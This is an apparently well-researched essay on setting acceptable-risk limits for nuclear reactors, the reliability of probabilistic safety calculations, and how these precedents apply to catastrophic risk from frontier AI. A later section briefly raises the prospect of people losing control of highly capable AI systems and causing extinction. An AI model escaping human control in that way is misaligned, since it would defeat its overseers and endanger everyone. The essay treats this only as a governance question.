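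The researchers in Oregon also compared lay people with experts. *Rating the Risks* reports that experts' judgements of risk closely followed annual deaths, while lay people's did so only moderately. Members of the League and a group of students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk on the list, but members of a local business and professional club ranked it eighth. Most of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll seemed to come from expectations of disaster. More than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths in an especially bad year. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths.

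Those respondents did not represent the whole country. *Images of disaster*, which describes the views of opponents of nuclear power, drew mostly on surveys at the University of Oregon and of League members in Eugene. But in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman trace the fear to images that date from the discovery of radioactivity and that nuclear weapons later made real, and to distrust after the mishandling of military waste.

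Attitudes can also change quickly. Pew Research Center surveys found that the share of Americans who favoured more nuclear plants rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025. Reactors did not become much safer in those five years. People may have started to value the electricity more, or to worry more about the alternatives, which is reasonable if acceptable risk depends on benefit. Such shifts make it harder to infer a fixed number for acceptable risk from what people tolerated in the past.

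### From everyday risks to a reactor

People can't accept a risk they don't know about. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which participants thought accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Most drivers also believe they are better than average. The risk a driver accepts may therefore be much smaller than the one in the statistics.

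Knowing about a risk doesn't show that people accept it either, if they have no good way to avoid it. Starr treated miners' wages as evidence of how much danger people will accept for money. But Otway and Cohen found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones had higher accident rates. Some miners were evidently taking more risk for less money, perhaps because they had no better job to go to. This is a problem for HSE, whose limits for workers and the public both started from the risks of dangerous jobs. If the people in those jobs had little choice, their exposure does not show that the public has agreed to a tenth of the same risk.

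Even when people knowingly choose a risk, we may learn little from it about whether they would accept a different one. Slovic and colleagues cite a calculation that an hour on a motorcycle is as dangerous as an hour of being 75 years old. This doesn't show whether either risk is acceptable, because people can choose whether to ride a motorcycle but not how old they are. X-rays and reactors are a closer comparison because both involve radiation. People dread X-rays much less, and Slovic and colleagues suggest that reactors' link with nuclear weapons may explain this. Patients also benefit from their X-rays and can usually refuse them, so some of the difference would remain even without that link.

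The NRC's objectives depend less on such comparisons than HSE's limits do. The NRC did not need to assume that Americans had accepted their other accident risks, only that an extra 0.1 percent was too small to cause special concern. This is a better argument, but it works only if few other activities are justified the same way. A thousand activities that each added 0.1 percent would double a person's risk of accidental death. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette described in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) how hazards that each look acceptable alone can add up to an unacceptable total.

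A risk that is fair when people impose it on one another may be unfair when a few bear it for everyone else, even if the risk is the same size. HSE compared its upper limit for the public with the average risk of dying in traffic, but most people who face traffic also use the roads, and drivers endanger one another. A family living beside a reactor bears a risk for people in a distant city who use the reactor's electricity, and does not endanger them in return.

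Finally, most everyday accidents kill one or two people at a time. Suppose a town has 1,000 people. In one case, an accident kills one resident at random every year. In the other, each year brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills everyone. Each resident's yearly risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases. But the second accident would destroy the town, along with everyone who might have mourned the dead or looked after their children. People can reasonably care about that difference, and car crash statistics don't show how much they care.

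Some economists think governments already care too much about the risk of many people dying at once. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that people overestimate rare dangers such as tornadoes and underestimate common ones such as heart disease, and that these errors add up. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, examines their charge that officials overreact to unlikely but conspicuous risks, including nuclear power. The charge is fair where people are wrong about the facts, for example if they expect 100,000 deaths from an accident that could kill 3,000. But someone who knows the right figure can still consider one disaster worse than 3,000 separate deaths without making a factual mistake. The survey answers about aviation complicate both views, since participants thought aviation was as likely as nuclear power to kill many people at once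 but were willing to let it become riskier.

### Consent and fair shares

Many philosophers think that even careful comparisons of risks leave out the main moral question. A person may take a risk for their own benefit, but when a company imposes the risk and other people get most of the benefit, their gain doesn't compensate the person who is harmed. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, builds on this idea, known as the separateness of persons, and on the priority of avoiding harm over providing benefits. Keating contrasts cost-benefit analysis with two more demanding standards, one requiring that an activity be safe and the other that its risks be reduced as far as feasible.

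Shrader-Frechette argued that imposing a serious risk requires the free and informed consent of the people exposed. She also saw that genuine consent is hard to get, because the people best placed to understand a danger and refuse it usually do refuse, while those who agree are often poor or badly informed. A community that accepts payment to host a reactor may therefore be getting a fair return for the risk, or may agree only because it badly needs the money. Accepting payment is better evidence of consent if residents could have refused without becoming worse off than before. Even then, a payment to the local council doesn't show that every resident agreed, and people downwind may get nothing.

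The usual reply, which supporters of referendums accept, is that no shared risk could win the consent of everyone exposed to it. Requiring that consent would also rule out roads, dams, hospitals that store oxygen and the coal plant built in place of a reactor. If every option imposes some risk on somebody who objects, a rule that forbids all such risks gives a government no way to choose.

I think this reply defeats the case for an individual veto, but it doesn't restore the argument from everyday risks. It shows that governments must sometimes impose risks without everyone's consent, but it doesn't show that people have consented to any particular level. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable test, under which a person may be exposed to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. People living near a reactor might then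 have to accept it if other communities host the dams, chemical plants and waste sites they benefit from. Somebody would have to check that the burdens are shared this way, and the regulator of one industry is badly placed to do so.

### What citizen panels could settle

Asking ordinary people to choose a level of risk after they had studied the subject would provide better evidence. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. A panel picked by lot, including some people who live near reactors, could test that doubt. Organisers would give members the estimated harm from an accident, the uncertainties, the alternatives and the cost of each extra safety measure. The panel would then choose between limits on the yearly chance of a large release, for example 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

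The wording would need great care. Slovic and colleagues report that people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When researchers told others that 80 million people catch it each year and asked how many die, the answers implied a rate of only 6 per 100,000. The same problem would arise with reactor limits. HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds remote, but for someone who lived at that limit for 70 years it comes to:

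70 × 1/10,000 = 0.7 percent, or about 1 in 140

Organisers could give some panels the yearly figure and others the lifetime one. If the panels still chose similar limits, that would be good evidence of a stable public view. If their limits differed by a factor of ten or more, the public would have no settled preference for a regulator to discover, and whoever set the limit would have to defend it as their own decision.

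Governments have held several panels on nuclear questions, but these dealt with whether to build nuclear facilities or how to regulate them, not how much risk to allow. In September 2007 the British government brought together 949 people in nine cities to discuss the future of nuclear power, according to Participedia, a database of public participation. The market research industry's standards body later upheld a complaint by Greenpeace that some of the information given to participants could have led them towards a particular answer. British regulators have also used a survey and two rounds of workshops to discuss how they assess new reactor designs.

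South Korea took more precautions in 2017, when a citizen panel considered whether to finish two partly built reactors. Nuclear experts checked the numerical claims in the panel's sourcebook, though nobody reviewed the other arguments. Half of the copies had two chapters in reverse order so that neither side always came first. Members had 15 days to read the sourcebook and could watch 11 video lectures, including one from each side on safety. About 60 percent voted to finish the reactors, and the government did so. In South Australia, two-thirds of a citizens' jury said in 2016 that the state should not store other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances.

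These panels show that members of the public can work through technical evidence and reach a decision, sometimes against a project and sometimes for it. Officials may still hesitate to let them set a limit. In *Citizen Panels for Hazard Management*, Renn and colleagues favour involving citizens from the start but acknowledge the worry that they will recommend expensive programmes. Asking a panel to choose between limits, with the cost of each stated, would test whether that worry is justified. The panel's choice would not amount to consent from the millions of people who weren't on it, so a parliament or regulator would still have to adopt the limit and answer for it.

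## Whether calculated accident risks are reliable enough to set limits by

A citizen panel, a parliament or a regulator could choose a limit of 1 in a million a year on large releases, but it would mean little unless somebody could tell whether a plant met it. Experience can't show this for a single plant, and even for all the world's reactors it takes a very long time. If reactors run for some number of reactor-years without an accident, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true frequency is below about three divided by that number. With 400 reactors running, showing that the frequency was below 1 in 10,000 would take:

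3 × 10,000 ÷ 400 = 75 years without an accident

For 1 in a million, it would take 7,500 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on calculations, and critics of numerical limits think the calculations aren't good enough.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The AEC began the first full calculation of reactor risk in 1972, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, the AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The work took three years and cost about $4 million. In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They put a neighbour's yearly risk of death in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, and calculated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000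 people as a meteorite was. They left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

The team thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way, so the true frequency of core melts could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. That range includes the benchmark of 1 in 10,000 that the NRC later adopted.

The NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating how often one cause disables several systems. Some errors overstated the risk. For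 example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

The industry thought the study had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13. A later paper, *WASH-1400* (1981), cites an industry report's conclusion that Rasmussen's team had not necessarily "greatly" understated the uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 13.

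In January 1979 the NRC (1979) said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. If they compared reactors with other dangers, they had to state how uncertain the figures were. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals based on a comparison between the risks from reactors and other dangers.

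The study ranked dangers better than it estimated the total risk. It found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

### What the later studies found

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. Their average core damage frequency was about 1 in 11,000 per reactor-year, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012). For each plant, the upper estimate was 10 to 100 times the lower one. The NRC warned readers to treat figures below 1 in 100,000 "with caution", partly because analysts had left out some kinds of accident.

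Surry, a plant in Virginia that Rasmussen's team had also studied, shows why such estimates change. Analysts had since learned that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps could fail, an important problem that the 1975 estimate had missed. This raised their estimate of how often small leaks begin tenfold. But the plant had also become safer, because its two reactors could by then share emergency cooling equipment, and the estimated frequency of core damage fell overall.

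The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)* page describes a more recent project that examined selected accidents at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The project's final report came out in 2012. The NRC found that the accidents would develop more slowly and release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had suggested. It also found that they would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths" and very little extra risk of cancer. Because the project covered only selected accidents, it can't show how often accidents of all kinds would happen.

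Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, drew a different conclusion from a draft that the Union of Concerned Scientists had obtained. The draft implied nearly 1,000 cancer deaths within 50 miles of the Pennsylvania plant, even with early evacuation. The two descriptions are compatible. Suppose 5 million people live within 50 miles and the accident gives each of them a 1 in 5,000 chance of fatal cancer:

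5,000,000 × 1/5,000 = 1,000 deaths

Each person's risk of dying of cancer would rise by only 0.02 percentage points, from about 25 percent. The NRC emphasised this individual risk, while Lyman emphasised the total.

### Counting the accidents

The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012, according to International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) figures in Raju (2014), *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*. GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, gives the number now operating as 415. If about that many ran throughout the years since, the total to date is:

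15,247 + 14 × 415 = about 21,000 reactor-years

The most serious accidents in that time damaged five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. With so few events, chance has a large effect on the count. Analysts usually allow for this with a Poisson interval, which gives the range of true frequencies that fit the count reasonably well if accidents happen at random.

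| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors | 5 | 21,000 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 13,000 |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 21,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 34,000 |
| Damaged reactors in the United States | 1 | 5,200 | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 |
| Damaged reactors, including smaller meltdowns | 8 | 21,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 6,100 |

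(The American total adds 15 years of just under 100 reactors to the 3,731 reactor-years that Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count up to the end of 2011.)

All four rates are higher than 1 in 10,000, but the first three intervals include it. If every reactor had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000, the expected number damaged by now would be about two, and the chance of five or more would be about 6 percent. That calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, but one tsunami caused them all. Raju counts them separately because each reactor also contributed to the total of reactor-years. This is right for estimating the rate per reactor, but the shared cause makes the uncertainty larger than the first row suggests.

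Only the last row rules out 1 in 10,000. It uses Raju's longer list, which adds two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. One of the French accidents melted 50 kilograms of fuel, a small part of a core, so it is debatable whether it belongs in the same count as Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting count four accidents up to 2011, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count ten, and *General Conclusions*, a chapter on reactor accidents, counts 11. The American figure depends just as much on which accidents are included. Most counts leave out the breeder reactor near Detroit that partly melted in 1966, because it was a demonstration plant, but including it would double the American rate.

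Better records would resolve some of this uncertainty. Governments report significant events to the IAEA, but Rose and Sweeting found that the public can see each report for only 12 months, so the two had to rely on lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic.

A single rate for all reactors since the 1950s may also be misleading, because most of the meltdowns on the longer lists happened early. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque allowed the rate to fall over time, their estimate for 2011 was about 1 in 31,000, much closer to the calculations for American plants. They also found that Fukushima's effect on the estimate depended on the model. The accident raised the estimate by 8 percent if the rate was constant, more than tripled it if the rate fell steadily, and multiplied it by about ten in the model they preferred, which gives more weight to recent years. The record is too short to show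 which model is right.

The makers of two new reactor designs, the EPR and the AP1000, calculated core damage frequencies of about 7 in 10 million and 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. Raju compared these figures with the accident record and found that so many accidents would have been almost impossible if reactors had been that safe, even allowing for steady improvement over the years. This is a strong argument against such figures for the reactors that produced the record. It is weaker against a new design, which might remove several old weaknesses at once, but there is no operating record to support the makers' figures either.

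### What the calculations miss

Shared causes are the best understood problem. Suppose an emergency generator fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If failures are independent, four generators will all fail once in 100 million times. Now suppose that 5 percent of failures come from something that disables all four, such as a flood or contaminated fuel:

1/100 × 5/100 = 1 in 2,000

The backup is then 50,000 times more likely to fail than first calculated, and a fifth generator would hardly help. Analysts allow for this, but they have little data for estimating the 5 percent.

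At Fukushima the tsunami disabled 12 of 13 emergency generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, this would happen about once in 100 billion years. No competent analyst would assume that generators fail independently in a flood. Estimating how often such a tsunami occurs is harder, because the average time between the worst floods or earthquakes may be much longer than the period the records cover.

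The event that starts an accident may also depend on the plant's condition. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticises calculations for assuming that it doesn't. A company that neglects maintenance will probably have both more broken pipes and more pumps that fail to start, so multiplying the average rates of these two failures will make its plant look safer than it is.

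The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that plant studies assumed that ageing did no damage, that the steel vessel around the core could not fail, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than they do. Corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant later showed that an old reactor can deteriorate badly before anyone notices.

Analysts also can't include an accident nobody has thought of. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to list every sequence of failures, though analysts could try to show that they had left out only small risks. This puts a practical limit on how low a believable estimate can be. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that analysts have overlooked a hazard that would damage the core once in 1,000 years:

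1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year

A cautious reader would then not put the real frequency below 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated one is. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's panel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

### Fukushima and the fatality goals

Even a perfect calculation can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Fukushima caused no early radiation deaths among the public, and any later cancers will probably be too few to detect. The NRC's health objectives count only deaths, so a plant could have accidents like it quite often and still meet them. Suppose an accident gives people within 10 miles an average of 10 mSv, which is probably more than most Fukushima evacuees received. On HSE's estimate, each of them then has a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. If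 the plant had such an accident every 250 years, the average yearly risk would be:

1/250 × 5/10,000 = 2 in a million

That is exactly the NRC's cancer objective. With 100 such plants, some region of the United States would have to evacuate every two or three years. A plant this bad would fail the benchmark for core damage, but it would meet the health objectives.

Calculated doses are low partly because NUREG-1150 assumed that 99.5 percent of the people within 10 miles would evacuate. Successful evacuation lowers the calculated death toll, but the objectives don't count lost homes, deaths from the strain of moving frail patients, or cancers that people survive. According to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, the UN's radiation committee attributed about 5,000 thyroid cancers to Chernobyl, but very few of those patients have died.

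The authors of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) tried to include everything by measuring accidents in dollars and counting each death as $6 million. Fukushima will cost at least $170 billion, according to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*. Even if the reactor accident had caused every one of the prefecture's 2,350 disaster-related deaths, they would come to:

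2,350 × $6 million = about $14 billion

Calculated accident risks seem to be less reliable when accidents are measured by cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concludes that the calculations understate the frequency of accidents costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

### The filtered vents

The choice of measure soon decided a case about filters on reactor containment vents. If operators have to vent the containment after a meltdown, a filter traps most of the radioactive particles, including the caesium that can make land uninhabitable for decades. Several European countries had fitted such filters after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

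In November 2012, NRC staff recommended requiring filters at 31 American boiling-water reactors, at a cost of about $15 million each. The benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost, so they justified the recommendation by the uncertainty of the calculations and the value of an extra layer of protection. In March 2013, the commissioners ordered vents that would still work after core damage but did not require filters. They told staff to study filtering further as a possible new rule.

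By 2015 staff had found that, even without filters, a neighbour's remaining risk was less than a tenth of the cancer objective. A backfit of this kind has to increase safety substantially, and no filter could do that when the risk was already so small. The commissioners ended work on a filter rule that August.

Some invented figures show how much depended on the measure. Suppose a plant has to vent after a meltdown once in 50,000 years, and that without a filter this gives the average neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. The yearly risk is 2 in 100 million, or 1 percent of the objective, so even a perfect filter would seem almost worthless. But suppose the filter would also prevent $40 billion of damage to land and property, and the plant has 20 years left to run:

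1/50,000 × 20 × $40 billion = $16 million

By that measure the filter is worth slightly more than it costs.

The commissioners' decision also had an engineering argument behind it. Plants were preparing to pump water into the containment if it was damaged, which would trap much of the radioactive material more cheaply than a filter. But long before, the commissioners had adopted goals that count only deaths, and so had decided that keeping land habitable would have little weight in such a test.

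### The defence of calculated limits

Defenders of the calculations don't claim that the totals are exact. The NRC says it combines probabilities with engineering judgement, and the calculations have often helped engineers find weaknesses. Rasmussen's team traced much of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a single valve arrangement, and the plants with that arrangement had dealt with the problem by the time Lewis's panel reported. Comparisons between designs are more reliable than totals, since an error that affects both designs equally cancels out, but they can still mislead if analysts have overlooked a hazard that affects only one design.

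Defenders also argue that safety margins allow for what is not known. This is convincing for the health objectives, which many plants meet by a factor of ten or more, but much less convincing for core damage. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque cite an industry estimate of about 1 in 50,000 for the American average, a fifth of the benchmark, but the uncertainty at a single plant can be a factor of ten or more.

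Supporters' best argument for calculating risks is that regulators would be no less uncertain without the calculations. The AEC staff who had judged "undue risk" without giving a figure were at least as uncertain as Rasmussen's team, but nobody could see how uncertain they were or check their reasoning. Lewis's panel could find the errors in the Reactor Safety Study because the study stated its assumptions, though often so obscurely that the panel struggled to follow them.

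A limit can account for the uncertainty by specifying how sure regulators must be that a plant meets it. Suppose analysts give a plant a middle estimate of 1 in 50,000, but see a 5 percent chance that the true frequency is worse than 1 in 5,000. The plant meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the rule uses the middle estimate, but fails if the rule demands 95 percent confidence. Analysts can calculate both figures, but choosing which one the rule should use means deciding whether the company or the people living nearby should bear the risk that the analysts are wrong. A parliament that set only the number would leave that choice to the regulator.

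## What the nuclear precedent means for catastrophic AI risk

Regulators and parliaments have set risk limits for reactors, and people can argue about how sure analysts must be that a plant meets them. Nobody has set such a limit for artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, mostly decide for themselves which dangers would stop a release, and they rarely state how likely a disaster would have to be for them to stop one.

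### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic, an American AI company, published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In a typical policy, the company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and promises extra safeguards for any model that has them. One company sets its threshold at a model that would let someone without expert training reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

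This is a capability threshold, because it describes what a model can do. A risk threshold would state the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Suppose a model gives an untrained attacker a 1 in 100 chance of making a working weapon, and 20 such attackers try each year. On average, one will succeed every five years. If safeguards stop 99 percent of the attempts, one will succeed every 500 years. The model has the same capability in both cases, so a company that publishes only a capability threshold hasn't said which of these outcomes it would accept.

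*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies' safety policies and scored one company 7 percent on setting a risk tolerance, because the company had only implied one through its capability thresholds. The paper recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments encouraged AI companies to publish thresholds for severe risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that 16 developers signed safety commitments there, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. The developers promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and most have used capabilities. The governments said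 they intended to identify thresholds too, but so far they have mostly required companies to write their own.

### What the laws and bills require

None of the main laws or bills limits the probability of an AI catastrophe:

| | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the threshold | Can a government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Each company | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Each company | Yes, under the AI Act |
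| California's SB 53 | In force | Each company | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect in January 2027 | Each company | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House | Each company, with a private verifier to check the largest | Only if catastrophe is imminent |
| Senate proposal | No text by mid-September | Undecided | Yes, but the extent is undecided |

The EU code sets the strictest requirements for a company's own criteria. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies must apply these criteria with a safety margin, to allow for capabilities that tests miss and for improvements to the model after testing. But a company can comply without giving a number, because it may express its estimate of a risk either as a probability or as a word such as "moderate".

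According to the text published by CounselStack, California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition sets a minimum for the harm but not for its probability. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use and how they respond when a model might cross them. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard about as open-ended as the AEC's "undue risk". The final law is closer to California's and relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

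In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new session in January. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

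That is nearly the opposite of the American rule for reactors, under which the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the expected harm is:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

The benefits are 50 times larger, so the model would pass. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, and a cautious verifier could give more weight to a disaster. But the bill sets no minimum level of safety that applies regardless of a model's value. A British study, by contrast, took the risk at Canvey Island, a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of more than 1,500 casualties, as the most any community should face.

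Under the bill, the government could intervene only when a catastrophe was imminent. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model, initially for up to 45 days, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, and states could not add their own rules on auditing or transparency for catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore write into law much the same burden of proof that the NRC's inspector general criticised at Davis-Besse.

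Republican and Democratic negotiators in the Senate want to give the government a stronger power to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would also have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing their most advanced systems (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

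### Borrowing methods from nuclear safety

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the most detailed case for limiting AI risk directly. It proposes that companies first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. The NRC similarly uses core damage frequency as a simpler stand-in for its health objectives.

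The weapons example shows how the second step would work. Suppose a company decides that it will not allow more than one successful attack in 500 years. If 20 people try each year and safeguards stop 99 percent of them, the highest chance of success that a model may give an attacker is:

1/500 ÷ (20 × 1/100) = 1 in 100

A model that gave attackers a better chance than this would need stronger safeguards. The capability threshold now has a reason behind it, and anyone who thinks 50 people would attempt an attack can recalculate it.

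Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets its risk limit in advance can't decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. It can also compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units. But a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. As part of the remedy, they propose that different assessors judge different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. They admit that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. In 1979 the NRC took much the same view of the probabilities in the Reactor Safety Study.

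Koessler and colleagues also call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. A regulator has a better claim than a company that profits from the release. But they also think that whoever sets a threshold must weigh AI's benefits against its harms, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. An AI regulator with a mandate as narrow as the NRC's or HSE's couldn't make the first of these judgements, and one with a wider mandate would be making a decision that many people think belongs to a legislature.

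Other proposals adopt the nuclear practice of placing the burden of proof on the developer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below limits set beforehand. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would apply this rule to a single large project to build AI with human-level abilities. The project's board would set the limits, perhaps with a lower limit for irreversible loss of control, and technical teams would have to convince the board that they could meet them before going further. The proposal acknowledges that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

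Some of the nuclear figures in these proposals are out of date. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* states that American reactor designs must show fewer than one large core melt in 10,000 years, but that figure comes from the NRC's 1983 trial goals, which never bound designers. Koessler and colleagues use a 50-mile radius for the NRC's measure of societal risk. That figure also comes from the trial goals, and the NRC replaced it in its final statement.

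The review by Ziosi and colleagues makes a more important mistake. It gives the British limits on "the risk of death" as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million "per plant-year". The numbers match HSE's, but the review omits that they limit the risk to any one member of the public. A reader could take 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a plant kills anybody in a given year. If 1,000 people each faced a risk at HSE's upper limit, the plant would kill one of them every ten years on average, rather than every 10,000 years.

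Ziosi and colleagues are more useful on how AI companies measure risk. Many companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what already exists. Some compare it with their own last model and others with a competitor's. The review warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every step looks small but the total keeps growing. Suppose each new model may add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and five companies each release four models in a year:

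5 × 4 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 500

Every release met the limit, but together they have raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 500. Reactor regulators overlook the same kind of cumulative risk when they license plants one at a time.

### The American objective and human extinction

Some people fear that AI could kill everyone, for example if people lost control of systems much more capable than themselves. In that case each person's yearly risk is simply the yearly chance of the event. The NRC's objective for prompt death allows a plant's average neighbour a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. Everyone on Earth is a neighbour of every AI company, so the same objective would have to cover the whole industry:

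5/10,000,000 = one extinction in 2 million years

If ten companies shared this equally, each could impose 1 in 20 million a year.

Expert estimates are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament in 2022. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over 78 years, these come to:

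3 percent ÷ 78 = about 1 in 2,600 a year

0.38 percent ÷ 78 = about 1 in 20,500 a year

The first is about 770 times the NRC's objective and the second about 100 times. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power within 100 years. That averages 1 in 2,000 a year, though the estimate includes outcomes that people would survive. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the same researchers might answer differently now.

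These figures are opinions rather than calculations from event trees and failure records, and the NRC would not accept them in a risk assessment. The two groups' estimates in the tournament differed by a factor of eight, which suggests that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk. But even the superforecasters' estimate would have to be about 100 times too high for the industry to meet the objective.

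It is also doubtful that the objective should apply at all. The NRC's reason for choosing it, that neighbours would have no special concern about so small a risk, takes no account of how many people would die together. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, the objective would allow an average of:

8.2 billion × 5/10,000,000 = 4,100 deaths a year

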